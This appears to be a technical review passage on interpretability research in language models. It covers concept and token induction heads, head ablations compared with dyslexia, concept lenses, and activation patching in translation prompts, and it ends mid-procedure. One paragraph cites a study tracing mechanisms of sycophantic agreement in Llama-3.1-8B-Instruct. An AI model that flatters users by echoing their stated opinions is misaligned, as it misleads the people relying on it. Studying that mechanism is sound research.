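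Some of the noise may come from words that the model can identify before their last token. After "window" and "p", it can already predict "windowpane", so a concept copier could usefully attend to "p" as well as "ane". This would lower its last-token score even though it still copies concepts. Feucht and colleagues give this as the reason last-token scores are lower overall.

The attention scores are useful because they don't depend on the tiny probability changes behind the ranking. Many of the top concept copiers attend to the ends of names, which would be hard to explain if the ranking were mostly chance. This also fits the evidence from Kaplan and colleagues that a word's last position can hold enough information to reproduce the whole word.

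### Heads that do both jobs

Some heads show signs of both token copying and concept copying. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b is the third-strongest token copier, yet in the "windowpane" example it also attends to "ane", the end of the word. Head 13.23 is a concept copier, but its next-token matching score is about 0.20. In every model, a few heads appear in the top 64 of both rankings.

Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word. The two tasks are the same for a single-token word, because its first token is also its last. A head that learned to copy the next item could therefore do both on much ordinary text, and the difference would appear only when the tokenizer splits a word. Some of OLMo-2-7b's top concept copiers score highly as token copiers earlier in training.

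The two rankings overlap, so removing the top 64 concept copiers in the translation tests also removes a few of the top token copiers. We should therefore expect some loss of verbatim copying even if the dual-route account is right.

### The concept lens

The copying scores and attention scores both come from running the model on particular prompts. A head's weights offer another kind of evidence, because they determine what it would extract from any position it attended to. If a head puts all its attention on one position with hidden state $x$, the formula from the first section reduces to $W_O W_V x$. The slides derive the concept lens from this by adding up the corresponding matrices for the top $k$ concept copiers:

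$$L_{C_k} = \sum_{(l,h) \in C_k} W_O^{(l,h)}\, W_V^{(l,h)}$$

$C_k$ is the set of those heads. Multiplying a hidden state by $L_{C_k}$ gives roughly what the heads together would write if they all attended to that position. The result would be exact if the heads were all in the same layer, but it is approximate across layers because each head normally reads the hidden state of its own layer. A token lens uses the top $k$ token copiers in the same way.

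On their project page, Feucht and colleagues apply the concept lens to the token "inals" at the end of "cardinals" in Llama-2-7b and convert the result into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens relate to sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the rest of the prompt. The token is always the same, so a matrix that extracted only its spelling should give much the same output in every context. The demonstration uses only one word, but it shows a sensitivity to meaning that the copying score could not, because a model can repeat "cardinals" without distinguishing which kind of cardinal is meant.

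### Vector arithmetic with the lenses

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) tested the lenses more systematically. The test comes from work on word2vec, a 2013 method for representing words as vectors. Word2vec's creators reported that relations between words often correspond to constant differences between vectors. If the difference between Athens and Greece is the same as the difference between Beijing and China, then Athens − Greece + China should be close to Beijing.

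For each word, they put a short phrase in front, such as "She travelled to", ran Llama-2-7b, and took the hidden state at the word's last token. They then multiplied that state by a lens $L$ and calculated

$$L x_{\text{Athens}} - L x_{\text{Greece}} + L x_{\text{China}} .$$

The answer counted as correct if $L x_{\text{Beijing}}$ was the nearest of the vectors for all the words in that task. The experiment compared the concept lens and the token lens, each made from 80 heads, with the raw hidden states and a lens made from all the heads in the model.

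Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 80% with the transformed states and 47% with raw ones. The abstract gives these figures without the tasks they cover, and the results differ considerably from task to task. The concept lens was best for capital cities and for family words such as "uncle" and "aunt". On capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model's own answers after five examples. The token lens did better where the spelling changes in a regular way, as in "code" and "coding". Both worked for plural nouns, which differ from the singular in meaning and in spelling, but only the token lens worked for verb forms such as "search" and "searches".

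This division is better evidence for two kinds of head than the copying scores are, because the copying experiments did not test capitals or verb endings, yet heads ranked by those experiments extract different information about them. The comparison with all heads also matters, since adding up many heads might have cleaned up the hidden states regardless of which heads were chosen. The selected heads did better than the full set on most tasks, but not on adverbs, comparatives or superlatives.

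Not every failure counts against the lenses. With opposites, the method would need

$$\text{possible} - \text{impossible} = \text{impossible} - \text{possible},$$

which holds only if the two words have the same vector. Some words are also unclear without context. Accuracy on currencies fell when Feucht and colleagues left out the introductory phrase, perhaps because a word like "real" does not look like money on its own. The poor results for present participles are harder to explain, as these seem simpler than capital cities. The nearest vector was often one of the words already in the sum.

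The full lens stretches some directions of the hidden state and shrinks others without removing any completely, although the word "subspaces" in the title suggests that it keeps only a few. A single head in Llama-2-7b can write in at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions, but the combined matrix of 80 heads covers all of them. Feucht acknowledges in the slides that the full lens is not a projection onto a true subspace. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest directions, accuracy stayed about the same, so the useful information fits into a small part of the space. This does not explain why the lens works better than raw hidden states.

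This evidence is also only partly independent of the translation experiments. The order of the heads does not depend on translation, but the number 80 comes from the main study, where it gave the clearest separation between translation and nonsense copying and the strongest effect when the researchers moved head outputs between translation prompts. The arithmetic also covers only Llama-2-7b, and a lens built from 80 heads cannot show what each head extracts.

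### Other heads called induction heads

Several other groups have extended the name "induction head" to other kinds of heads. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, studied heads in InternLM2-1.8B that encode grammatical and semantic relations between words, whereas a concept induction head copies the same word forward. The symbolic induction heads of Yang and colleagues (2025) work with abstract patterns. Given "red blue red" and then "cat dog", such a head would help the model continue with "cat", because the third word in the pattern repeats the first. Feucht and colleagues equate these heads with function vector heads. The n-gram heads of Akyürek and colleagues (2024) extend ordinary induction from single tokens to sequences of several tokens, called n-grams.

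*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) still uses the older definition, counting a head as an induction head only if it passes both the prefix-matching and the copying test on repeated random tokens. Only seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pass both. The study also finds ten heads that carry a stated opinion into the model's answer. All ten fail the copying test, even though they can carry an opinion that shares no tokens with the answer. A concept induction head could also fail this test, because random text contains no words for it to fetch and its effect may reach the output only through later layers.

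## Removing heads and measuring what fails

A model could contain heads that can carry whole words but hardly use them to translate. To test whether translation depends on these heads, Feucht and colleagues disabled the top heads in each ranking and ran the vocabulary lists again. They modelled the experiment on studies of people who lose part of their ability to read after a brain injury.

### Two ways to lose the ability to read

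Psychologists describe two routes for reading. A reader can turn letters into sounds one after another, which also works for unfamiliar words, or recognise a familiar word as a whole and go straight to its meaning.

In 1966, John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient who, after a brain injury, read the word CANARY as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". Sounding out CANARY could never lead to "parrot", so he must have reached the meaning without being able to use the spelling. This condition is called deep dyslexia. In 1973 they described its opposite, surface dyslexia, in which people can read only by sounding words out.

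Deep dyslexia alone would be weak evidence for two routes, because sounding out words may just be the harder task, as translation may be for a model. Suppose an injury leaves a person with general reading capacity $R$, and that sounding out needs at least $a$ and reading for meaning at least $b$. If $a > b$, then any injury that takes away reading for meaning ($R < b$) also takes away sounding out ($R < a$). This difference in difficulty could explain patients who lose only sounding out, but not patients who lose only reading for meaning. Finding both kinds of patient, a double dissociation, therefore rules out this explanation.

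A double dissociation doesn't prove that there are two separate systems, though. Every head in a language model might do some of both jobs in different proportions, and removing the heads at one end of that range and then those at the other would produce a similar result. Some heads score highly in both rankings, so this is a real possibility here.

### What happened in Llama-2-7b

For each of the four models, Feucht and colleagues mean-ablated the top $k$ heads from one ranking at a time, for increasing values of $k$, and measured accuracy on every task. The translation prompts go from five input languages into English. Accuracy is again relative to the intact model.

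| Task | Concept induction heads removed | Token induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Falls quickly | Largely survives |
| Synonyms | Falls quickly | Largely survives, from a low start |
| Antonyms | Falls quickly | Largely survives |
| Capitalisation | Survives | Largely survives |
| English copying | Survives | Survives |
| Nonsense-token copying | Survives | Fails |

The qualifier "largely" is needed because Feucht and colleagues describe the effect of removing token heads in two slightly different ways. In their paper, they say it damages nonsense copying without affecting the tasks that a model can do by meaning. On the project page, they say only that nonsense copying declines much faster than the other tasks. The second description is safer, since every task must eventually fail if enough heads are removed.

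The low starting accuracy on synonyms also makes that curve noisier relative to its starting value. To use invented starting accuracies, if the intact model gets 80% of 1,024 prompts right, the standard error is about 1.25 percentage points, or 1.6% of the starting accuracy. If it gets 10% right, the standard error is 0.9 points, or 9% of the starting accuracy. A synonym curve could therefore look flat despite a modest decline.

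Feucht and colleagues ranked the token heads by how well they copy random tokens, so removing the best of them was almost bound to harm nonsense copying. The loss of translation after removing concept heads is more informative, because the ranking of those heads did not involve translation.

English copying survives both removals, as it should if either route can do it, but it is a little odd that copying survives so well without the token heads. We might expect a model working from meaning alone to write "start" for "begin", much as Marshall and Newcombe's patient said "parrot" for "canary". Perhaps the concept heads carry enough detail to identify the exact word, or perhaps lower-ranked token heads, which are still active, supply what is missing. The nine repeated words already in the prompt also make it very clear that a synonym would be wrong.

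### The other three models

Llama-3-8b behaves much like Llama-2-7b, except that its capitalisation seems to draw on both kinds of head.

In OLMo-2-7b, removing the concept heads also makes the model worse at copying nonsense, although it still copies English well. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the concept heads and the token-copying heads overlap more in this model. One could test that by removing only heads that rank high as concept heads and low as token-copying heads. If overlap is the whole explanation, the model should still copy nonsense well.

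Pythia-6.9b departs from the pattern in the other direction. Removing its token heads damages translation, synonyms and antonyms as well. Feucht and colleagues write that they have no good explanation for this, but they point out that Pythia had far less training than the other models. The two routes may not yet be fully separate at that stage. OLMo-2-7b's developers have released checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so the ablation could be repeated on one from about the same stage. If that checkpoint also lost translation, the training explanation would be much more plausible.

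Fusion doesn't fully explain Pythia's results. Without the token heads, Pythia does worse on tasks that depend on meaning but still copies English fairly well. If the removal had badly damaged both routes, English copying should have failed too. Maybe each route loses only part of its function, and together they can still copy familiar English words.

In all four models, removing concept heads harms the meaning tasks much more than the surface tasks. But the clear two-way pattern appears only in the two Llama models, which come from the same company, so it is hard to say how general the separation is.

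### Longer words separate the routes better

In a smaller experiment in Llama-2-7b that held word length constant, removing the concept heads did less damage to translation when the French words were single tokens. The gap between translation and nonsense copying remained, but it was clearer for words of two or three tokens.

This is roughly what one would expect if concept heads specialise in retrieving words that the model has assembled from several tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that token heads may help with translation when a word is a single token. If so, the labels "token" and "concept" describe what the heads do with split words, and their roles are less distinct for single-token words.

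There is another possible explanation. Tokenizers keep frequent words whole, so the single-token French words are probably also the common ones. A model knows common words better and might translate them correctly from a weaker signal, whichever heads supply it. Comparing short and long words of equal frequency would help. A neater test would force the tokenizer to split a common word, as Busigin and Pinter did with "poor", because then the word and its frequency stay the same and only the number of tokens changes. (The unusual split might confuse the model for other reasons, so the intact model would have to pass the test first.)

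Far fewer Russian words than French words were single tokens in Wendler and colleagues' lists. If the harm from removing concept heads depends on the input word's token count, removing them should harm translation from Russian more than from French.

### Copying a sentence without the token heads

A word list can show that copying has failed, but not what the model does instead. To find out, Feucht and colleagues disabled the top 32 token induction heads (about 3% of all heads in Llama-2-7b) and gave the models whole sentences to copy. They put each sentence into the prompt twice so that repeating it again would be the obvious continuation.

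The intact Llama-2-7b copied the test sentence exactly, including the part that reads "have caught myself borrowing a kind of opalescent light from my poet's fiery orb". Without the 32 heads, the model wrote "caught myself many times borrowing from his fiery orb a kind of opalescent light". It moved a phrase, replaced "my poet's" with "his", changed "in many cases", from earlier in the sentence, to "many times", and left out "not without pleasure".

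On the project page, Feucht and colleagues compare this to giving the model deep dyslexia. The resemblance is partial, because the patient replaced single words while the model mostly rearranges phrases.

Llama-3-8b gave a similar result with computer code. Given a four-line Python loop that collects every second item of a list, it produced a single line that does the same thing. The other models' versions were wrong. Llama-2-7b also produced a single line, but it looped through nested lists, which the original did not contain.

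The sentence copies vary in quality too. In OLMo-2-7b's version, the narrator rereads the poet's lines, whereas in the original he rereads his own comments on them. Pythia-6.9b started correctly, then made up an ending about finding the comments true and agreeing with them. When Feucht and colleagues disabled only 16 heads and supplied more of the opening, Pythia copied the sentence almost word for word. They had originally chosen to disable 32 heads because that was enough to make most models paraphrase without stopping copying altogether.

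These examples are striking, but the models' word choices were partly random, and the paper doesn't count how often a paraphrase kept the meaning. The paraphrases could also arise without any retrieval of meaning. The remaining token heads might still copy distinctive fragments such as "opalescent light" and "fiery orb", and the model's general knowledge of English could fill in the rest. Disabling the concept heads as well would help decide between these explanations. If the paraphrases came from the concept route, the outputs should no longer keep the meaning, and English copying on the vocabulary lists should also fail.

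Other outputs make the word-list scores harder to interpret. With the same number of token heads disabled, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a vocabulary list to copy in full. Llama-3-8b copied all ten words but left out the numbers. Llama-2-7b was given a list that began with "hospital" and "visage", and it instead wrote sentences that began with a woman in hospital whose face was covered in bandages. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of the words and wrote lines such as "English to French" instead.

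This is compatible with the finding that English copying survives, because the prompt in the scored test already contains nine completed lines and the model only has to fill in the tenth. The high score therefore means that the model can still retrieve a word when the surrounding text fixes the format, but not that it can still copy a list.

### How many heads have to go?

The 80 concept heads whose removal separates translation and nonsense copying most clearly in Llama-2-7b make up 7.8% of the model's heads.

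Removing the 80 heads as a group doesn't show which of them retrieve meaning. Most of the copying scores are small, so some of the heads could be in the group by chance and contribute nothing to translation. Researchers could check by disabling all but one head in the group at a time, or by removing the lowest-ranked heads first. If removing the lowest 40 made no difference, the claim would apply to a much smaller set.

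In other experiments, removing fewer heads was enough to seriously impair the models. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Even a minimal ablation of induction heads lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, to nearly random guessing. On ordinary language tasks, the models lost most of the usual benefit of having examples in the prompt.

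This seems to conflict with Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3-8b can still translate without its top token heads. The groups may have removed different heads, since there are several ways to identify an induction head. The prompts may also matter, because Feucht and colleagues' vocabulary lists include the heading "English translation:", so the model still has an instruction even if it can no longer learn the task from examples. Şahin and colleagues' prompts contain only pairs of words. If the model can still translate because of the heading, removing token heads should do much more harm with the word-pair prompts.

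### Is it just general damage?

Removing any 80 heads might disrupt a model. The usual control is to remove the same number of randomly chosen heads, as in the experiments on hierarchical token sequences. The April 2025 version of Feucht and colleagues' paper reports no such control.

In Llama-2-7b, removing as many token heads as concept heads leaves translation largely intact, so the number of heads removed can't fully explain why removing concept heads harms translation. Their position might still matter, since the top concept heads tend to sit in earlier layers than the top token heads. Damage in an earlier layer affects every layer after it, and translation may need more of those later layers than copying does.

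A random ablation could easily remove as many heads from each layer as the concept ablation does. Repeating it with several random sets would also show how much the result varies. If translation survived all of them, there would be little reason left to suspect general damage. Nonsense copying survives the concept ablation in the Llama models, which is already some evidence against general damage. The evidence is weaker for OLMo-2-7b, where the ablation impairs nonsense copying.

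### Other heads may compensate

Other heads can make up for a missing one, as Olsson and colleagues warned. For example, some late heads lower the score of a token that earlier heads copy too strongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copying head adds 5 to the score of the right token and a later head subtracts 2, for a total of 3. If researchers disable the copying head, the later head has nothing to correct and contributes 0. The score falls by only 3, although the copying head contributed 5.

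When other heads compensate in this way, ablation underestimates what the removed head does. This hardly weakens the finding that translation fails without the concept heads, because any compensation was too small to prevent the failure. It matters more for the tasks that survive ablation. Token heads may regularly help Llama-2-7b translate, with other heads compensating when they are removed. The ablations support the claim that the Llama models can translate without the top token heads and copy nonsense without the top concept heads. This is narrower than the conclusion in Feucht and colleagues' abstract that the two routes "operate independently".

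### Lost words or lost instructions

Translation could also fail because the model no longer has the instruction to translate. In both Llama models, the strongest concept copier is also the strongest function vector head, so every concept ablation starts by disabling the most important known source of task information. Repeating the experiment with that head active would show how much of the loss it causes.

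Removing the concept heads hurts performance on synonyms and antonyms as well as translation. The synonym and antonym tasks involve no change of language, so losing track of the output language can't be the model's only problem. The model can still capitalise words, although that task also requires it to do something other than repeat the word. If the concept heads supplied instructions of every kind, removing them should have hurt capitalisation too.

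But capitalisation may be a special case. Its nine completed answers are all in capitals, and a model can pick up that pattern from the tokens without knowing what any of the words mean. The synonym task has no such visible pattern, so the concept heads could still be supplying the instruction for tasks like it, either alongside the word or instead of it.

The wrong answers could help identify what an ablated model has lost, but the accuracy scores don't distinguish between them. A model that wrote "saumons" again on line ten would probably have lost the instruction to translate, while one that wrote "trout" would have lost the word.

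## Moving hidden states between translation prompts

When an ablated model fails to translate a word, the ablation may have removed information about the word or about the instruction to translate it. Dumas and colleagues could distinguish the two by patching the hidden state from one translation prompt into another, rather than disabling any part of the model, and checking which parts of the answer changed. Patching moves the contributions of all the heads at that position at once.

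### Four possible answers

In the experiment with "book" and "lemon", the source prompt translates the German "Buch" into Italian, and the base prompt translates the French "citron" into Chinese. Both prompts end with the quotation mark that opens the answer. After a chosen layer, the patch replaces the base prompt's hidden state at that mark with the source prompt's.

The remaining layers can still read the rest of the base prompt, including "citron" and the five French-Chinese examples. If the moved state lacks information needed for the answer, the model can get it from that text.

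| Answer | What the moved state already contained |
|---|---|
| 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | Neither the word nor the output language |
| limone (lemon, in Italian) | The output language only |
| 书 (book, in Chinese) | The word's meaning only |
| libro (book, in Italian) | Both |

The first answer could also arise in another way. The moved state might already specify Italian, and later layers might replace that with Chinese.

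### Language first, then the word

Llama-2-7b's answer depended on the layer at which they moved the state. Up to layer 11, the model still wrote the Chinese for lemon. From layer 12 to layer 16 it tended to write "limone", and from about layer 17 to the last layer, 31, it wrote "libro". The Chinese word for book never became likely.

The model therefore seems to determine the output language before it retrieves the word. At layer 14, for example, the moved state already specifies Italian but doesn't yet contain BOOK (capitals denote the concept in any language). The later layers retrieve "citron" from the base prompt and translate it into Italian, although neither prompt was for French-to-Italian translation.

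Dumas and colleagues used their prompts that contain no translation task to check what the state contains before layer 12. When they moved a state from a prompt that paired unrelated words in random languages, the model translated as well as before if the move was made at any of layers 0 to 11. Such a prompt can't specify Chinese, so the model must still have been able to determine the output language after the move, from the rest of the base run. Moving a state from a prompt with no examples, only a label and a quotation mark, made translation worse from layer 4 onwards. Replacing the quotation marks with "@" made translation worse in the first few layers but hardly affected it in layers 5 to 11. They conclude that in those layers the state mainly marks where the next word belongs, whichever symbol stands there.

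The steps are less distinct in Llama-3-8b, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The rise of "limone" in the middle layers is smaller in these models, which suggests that they determine the language and the word closer to the same time.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) used a similar design to separate the output language's word order from its vocabulary. In one example, the base prompt's answer is "voiture verte" (French for "green car"), with the noun first, and the source prompt's answer is "rode stoel" (Dutch for "red chair"), with the adjective first. In Llama-3-8b, patching at layer 14 produced "verte", a French adjective in the Dutch position. At layer 17 the answer became "groene", the Dutch for green, and at layer 19 it became "rode", the Dutch for red. Word order changed first, then language, then concept, in eight of nine combinations of model and sentence type. However, the separate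 effect of word order was modest, and negligible in one of the three models, so the evidence is stronger for the later two steps.

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reports what looks like the opposite order for factual questions. In one example, the researchers move the state at the end of "France's capital is" into the Spanish prompt "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is"). In the middle layers of two multilingual models, XGLM and EuroLLM, patches of this kind often produced the capital in Spanish, "París". The answer position therefore held the relation "capital of" before it held the output language. In a third model, mT5, the two arrived at about the same time.

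Fierro and colleagues present this as a contrast with Dumas and colleagues, but the two studies agree when their answers are compared. A relation is not quite the counterpart of BOOK. "Capital of" specifies what to do with France, much as the instruction to translate specifies what to do with "Buch". The counterpart of "libro" is the answer, Paris, which came after the language in this study too. When the base prompt was "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is"), the models often gave Germany's capital in English but seldom France's capital in Spanish.

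### Independent or entangled

The order of the steps does not settle what the model retrieves from "citron". Dumas and colleagues set out two hypotheses. Under the first, the model represents concept and language independently. It works out the output language, identifies the concept, and then expresses the concept in that language. Under the second, a concept is always entangled with a language, so the model represents LEMON-in-French and needs a specific procedure to convert it to LEMON-in-Chinese. For ten languages, the model would have to learn ten procedures for expressing concepts under the first hypothesis, one per output language, and ninety conversion procedures under the second, one for each ordered pair of languages.

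"Limone" fits both hypotheses, because a model with a French-Italian procedure would also write it. Dumas and colleagues therefore moved a different hidden state. They took the state at the last token of the word to be translated and used it to replace the state at the last token of "citron", at a starting layer and every later layer. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), which uses their design, explains that later computation suppresses a patch at a single layer.

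With any starting layer from 0 to 15, the model gave a high probability to the Chinese word for "book", the answer missing from the first experiment. It had changed the word and kept the output language. But the second hypothesis also allows this result, since the model could have applied a German-Chinese procedure to BOOK-in-German.

To separate the hypotheses, they averaged the hidden states for one concept over several languages. If concept and language are independent, the state for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is roughly a sum, $z_{C,\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$, and the average over $k$ languages is

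$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C,\ell_i} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}.$$

If languages share a code for a concept, averaging its hidden states across them preserves the concept and mixes only the language part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state's first component represents the concept and its second the language. If BOOK is (4, 3) in German, (4, 2) in Dutch and (4, −5) in Russian, the average is (4, 0), which keeps the full value for BOOK. If each language had its own code for the concept, such as (4, 3), (−2, 2) and (1, −5), the average would be (1, 0), which might not stand for anything.

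The five source prompts had German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. Dumas and colleagues inserted the average of their hidden states into the French-Chinese prompt. The probability of the correct Chinese word rose above the level they had reached with a single source prompt, whereas the entanglement hypothesis predicts that it should fall. They found the same improvement in Mistral 7B, Llama-3-8b, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama-2 70B, and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual.

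Averaging can improve results by cancelling noise, such as noise from the example words in a prompt. To test for this, Dumas and colleagues averaged over five sets of examples while keeping German and Italian fixed. This did not improve results, so the improvement seems to require different languages. They compare averaging across languages to a majority vote, in which languages that the model maps well to the concept make up for one that it maps badly.

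Chinese is both an input language in the average and the output language of the base prompt, which weakens the main result a little. A fifth of the average comes from a position where the model has just read the Chinese word it is supposed to write, so some of the gain could come from copying that word.

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, removed this possibility when they repeated the test on EuroLLM-1.7B. They left English and both languages of the base prompt out of the average. For French into English, for example, they averaged over 42 pairs of other languages. They also drew on 398 different nouns and scored whole words. For most language pairs, the model still did as well as, or better than, it did when translating the same concept in the ordinary way. (They repeated this on versions of the model from different stages of training, which belongs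 with the evidence from training.)

Their manual check of the answers suggests that some of these gains don't come from better translation. For example, the French "pêche" means both peach and fishing, and an ordinary French-English prompt doesn't show which is meant. Averaging over the German "Pfirsich" and the Spanish "melocotón" removes the ambiguity, so the score rises even though the model is no better at translating from French. Similarly, Körner and colleagues found that EuroLLM sometimes copied a French word that is spelled like an English one, such as "coin", which means corner. A patch that replaces the French word can stop the copying.

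This caveat affects the improvement more than the main argument. Even if averaging only removed ambiguities, the model could still use a mixture of states from several languages, which is hard to explain if each language has its own code. But the test doesn't rule out that the states keep some language-specific information. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that concept and language may be entangled in subtler ways, and that they tested only simple concepts. They did not try words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no single equivalent in many languages.

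### Asking for a definition

The translation experiments score only the first token of the answer, which is weak evidence that a hidden state carries a word's whole meaning. Dumas and colleagues also had the model write a definition. The prompt gives several words with their definitions, such as "apple" with "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin", and ends with a word to define. They replaced the hidden state at that word's last token with an average hidden state for a different concept and let the model continue.

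If the average contained only enough information to start the right word, the definition should be vague or wrong. A separate model turned each definition into a vector, which was scored by its closeness to the vectors of BabelNet definitions of the same concept. Llama-2-7b's definitions from averaged states scored about as well as, or better than, those it generated from the word itself. Averages from translation prompts worked about as well as averages from definition prompts, so the model appears to build a similar representation of the word for both tasks. The trend also held in Aya 23 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

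Closeness between vectors is a loose measure of a definition's quality. "A sour fruit" would probably be close to the definitions of lemon, but it describes a lime equally well. Dumas and colleagues included the similarity to definitions of other concepts as a baseline, but comparing with the nearest related concept would be a stricter test.

### When the meaning leaves the word

The patch at the word's own position stops working at layer 16, which is the most useful result for studying attention heads. If the patch starts at layer 15, the model writes the Chinese for "book", but if it starts at layer 16 or later, the model writes the Chinese for "lemon", even though the patch overwrites the last token of "citron" in every remaining layer. By that point, later layers no longer depend on this position for the word's meaning.

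In the first experiment, moving the state from the end of the source prompt begins to produce "libro" at layer 16 or 17, so BOOK has reached the answer position by then. At about the same layer, patching the state at the word's position stops having an effect. Only attention can carry information from one position to another, so some attention heads in the middle of the network must have moved the word's meaning to the answer position. This conclusion holds whether or not the averaging test succeeds.

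Moving hidden states between prompts doesn't identify which heads are involved. Dumas and colleagues note that the concept seems to enter the answer position over several layers, from about 16 to 20, and those layers alone contain 160 heads. The meaning could also pass through a position in between, such as the label "中文" (Chinese).

Head 14.1, Feucht and colleagues' top concept copier in this model, reads the word's position before layer 15, so a patch that starts at layer 15 comes too late to change what it retrieves. The head would still retrieve information about "citron", yet the model writes the Chinese word for "book". Other heads in later layers must therefore also retrieve the word and outweigh whatever head 14.1 contributed.

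The hidden state at the end of "Buch" can include the German spelling and the word's role in the prompt as well as its meaning, and a patch moves all of this together. Finding out which part particular heads carry requires moving those heads' outputs instead, which Feucht and colleagues did with the same kind of prompts.

### Is the shared representation an English word?

The averaging test doesn't rule out the possibility that the model turns the German "Buch", the Dutch "boek" and the Spanish "libro" into the English word "book" before it writes anything in Chinese. The three hidden states would then have "book" in common, and their average would work just as well as an average of language-neutral concepts. Dumas and colleagues left English out of the source prompts in this test, but that doesn't prevent the model from translating into English internally.

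The target language in all of Feucht and colleagues' vocabulary lists is English. If the model had already translated "saumons" and stored the English word "salmon" at the end of the French word, a head could produce the translation by copying "salmon" from there.

The idea of an internal English goes back to Wendler and colleagues. They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's hidden state into token scores as if it came from the last layer. When Llama-2 translated "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers gave "flower", and only the last layers gave 花. In the 70-billion-parameter model, which has 80 layers, no language dominated in layers 1 to 40, English dominated in layers 41 to 70, and Chinese dominated in the last ten. Nearly 90% of Llama-2's training text was English, and 0.13% was Chinese.

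Wendler and colleagues also measured how much of each hidden state lies in the directions that determine token scores. This share stayed low until about layer 70, so until then most of the state held information that the logit lens can't show. They proposed that the middle layers represent concepts, not that the model translates into English first. In their view, these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because of the training text. The logit lens can only output tokens, so it would show "flower" even if the state represented the concept of a flower rather than the English word.

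Their evidence also comes from the answer position. English tokens appearing there in the middle layers don't show that the model stored an English word at the end of "fleur". Applying the lens at the French word would be more relevant to the heads. However, the lens is designed to read predictions of the next token, which after "fleur" is a quotation mark.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the stronger claim that models choose meaningful words in a space centred on English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the intermediate layers. In Mandarin, it appeared for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B and 71% in Gemma-2-27b. In the Aya and Llama models, it appeared much more often for nouns and verbs than for grammatical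 words. Some cases in Dutch or German are uncertain because a word such as "water" is spelled the same in English, but this is rarely a problem in Mandarin.

They also tried to steer the models towards a topic by adding a vector to the hidden states. To make a sentence more loving, for instance, one can add the difference between the states for "love" and "hate". Vectors computed from English text worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing, even when that language was French or Mandarin. They argue that vectors from any language should work about equally well in a language-neutral space.

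That doesn't quite follow, because a model trained on far more English may form clearer representations from English text, and a clearer vector for the same language-neutral concept would also steer better. Schut and colleagues' experiment with capital cities points partly the other way. When they mixed the hidden states for "capital of Canada" in English and Dutch, the models could still give the right answer, as expected if the state is roughly the sum of a fact and a language, though they leaned towards answering in English.

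Later work also makes it less likely that models literally translate through English. In *Separating Syntax from Language*, Llama-3-8b and Aya Expanse showed English words in their middle layers, but in the word order of the output language. When they translated the German for "red apple" into French, where the noun comes first, the English word that appeared was "apple". A third model, mGPT, was trained on a corpus in which no language dominates, and it showed no English words in its middle layers. According to the same study, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that models develop shared representations largely regardless of the mix of languages in training. The bias toward English seems to depend on the model, which fits Wendler and colleagues' account better than the idea that models always translate through English.

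A more direct test would use words that are ambiguous in English but not in other languages. English uses "tie" for both a necktie and a drawn match, while German has "Krawatte" and "Unentschieden", and Spanish has "corbata" and "empate". An experimenter could take the hidden state at the end of "Unentschieden" and insert it into a French-Spanish prompt. If the model had turned the German word into the English "tie", both "corbata" and "empate" should become more likely. If the state represents the concept of a drawn match, only "empate" should. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) reports such mix-ups in ordinary output, giving "cravate", French for necktie, as an example of interference from the English "tie". Patching would help show whether the confusion is already in the hidden state at the word or arises later.

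A rise in "corbata" would be good evidence that the model uses an English word internally, provided that no similar rise occurred for pairs of concepts that have different words in English. The absence of a rise would be harder to interpret, because the hidden state for an English word depends on its context, as the different readings of "cardinals" showed. A model could therefore use the English word "tie" internally, in a state that already represents only the drawn match.

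The reverse test uses concepts that English separates and other languages combine. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) ran it on NLLB-200, a dedicated translation model. Within a single language, pairs such as bark and skin, which languages from at least three families express with one word, had an average similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.29 for pairs that no language in the database combines. The difference remained even in languages that have two unrelated words for the pair. But languages tend to combine concepts that are already alike, and bark and skin would probably be fairly close in a space built around English too.

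## Moving the outputs of chosen heads between translation prompts

When Dumas and colleagues moved a hidden state, they moved the contributions of every head that had written to that position. Feucht and colleagues used the same translation prompts but moved only the outputs of the top concept induction heads, ranked by how well they copy whole names. If the model then writes the source word in the base prompt's output language, those heads supply the word in a form that doesn't determine the language of the answer.

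### From "niño" to 孩子

In their main example, the source prompt translates Spanish into Italian and ends with "niño" (child), so the right answer is "bambino". The base prompt translates Japanese into Chinese. With "lemon" as an illustrative base word, and without the five solved examples, the prompts end like this:

```
source prompt:  ... Español: "niño" - Italiano: "
base prompt:    ... 日本語: "レモン" - 中文: "
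```

To patch 80 heads, the experimenters do the following:

1. They run the source prompt and save the output of each of the 80 heads at the final quotation mark.
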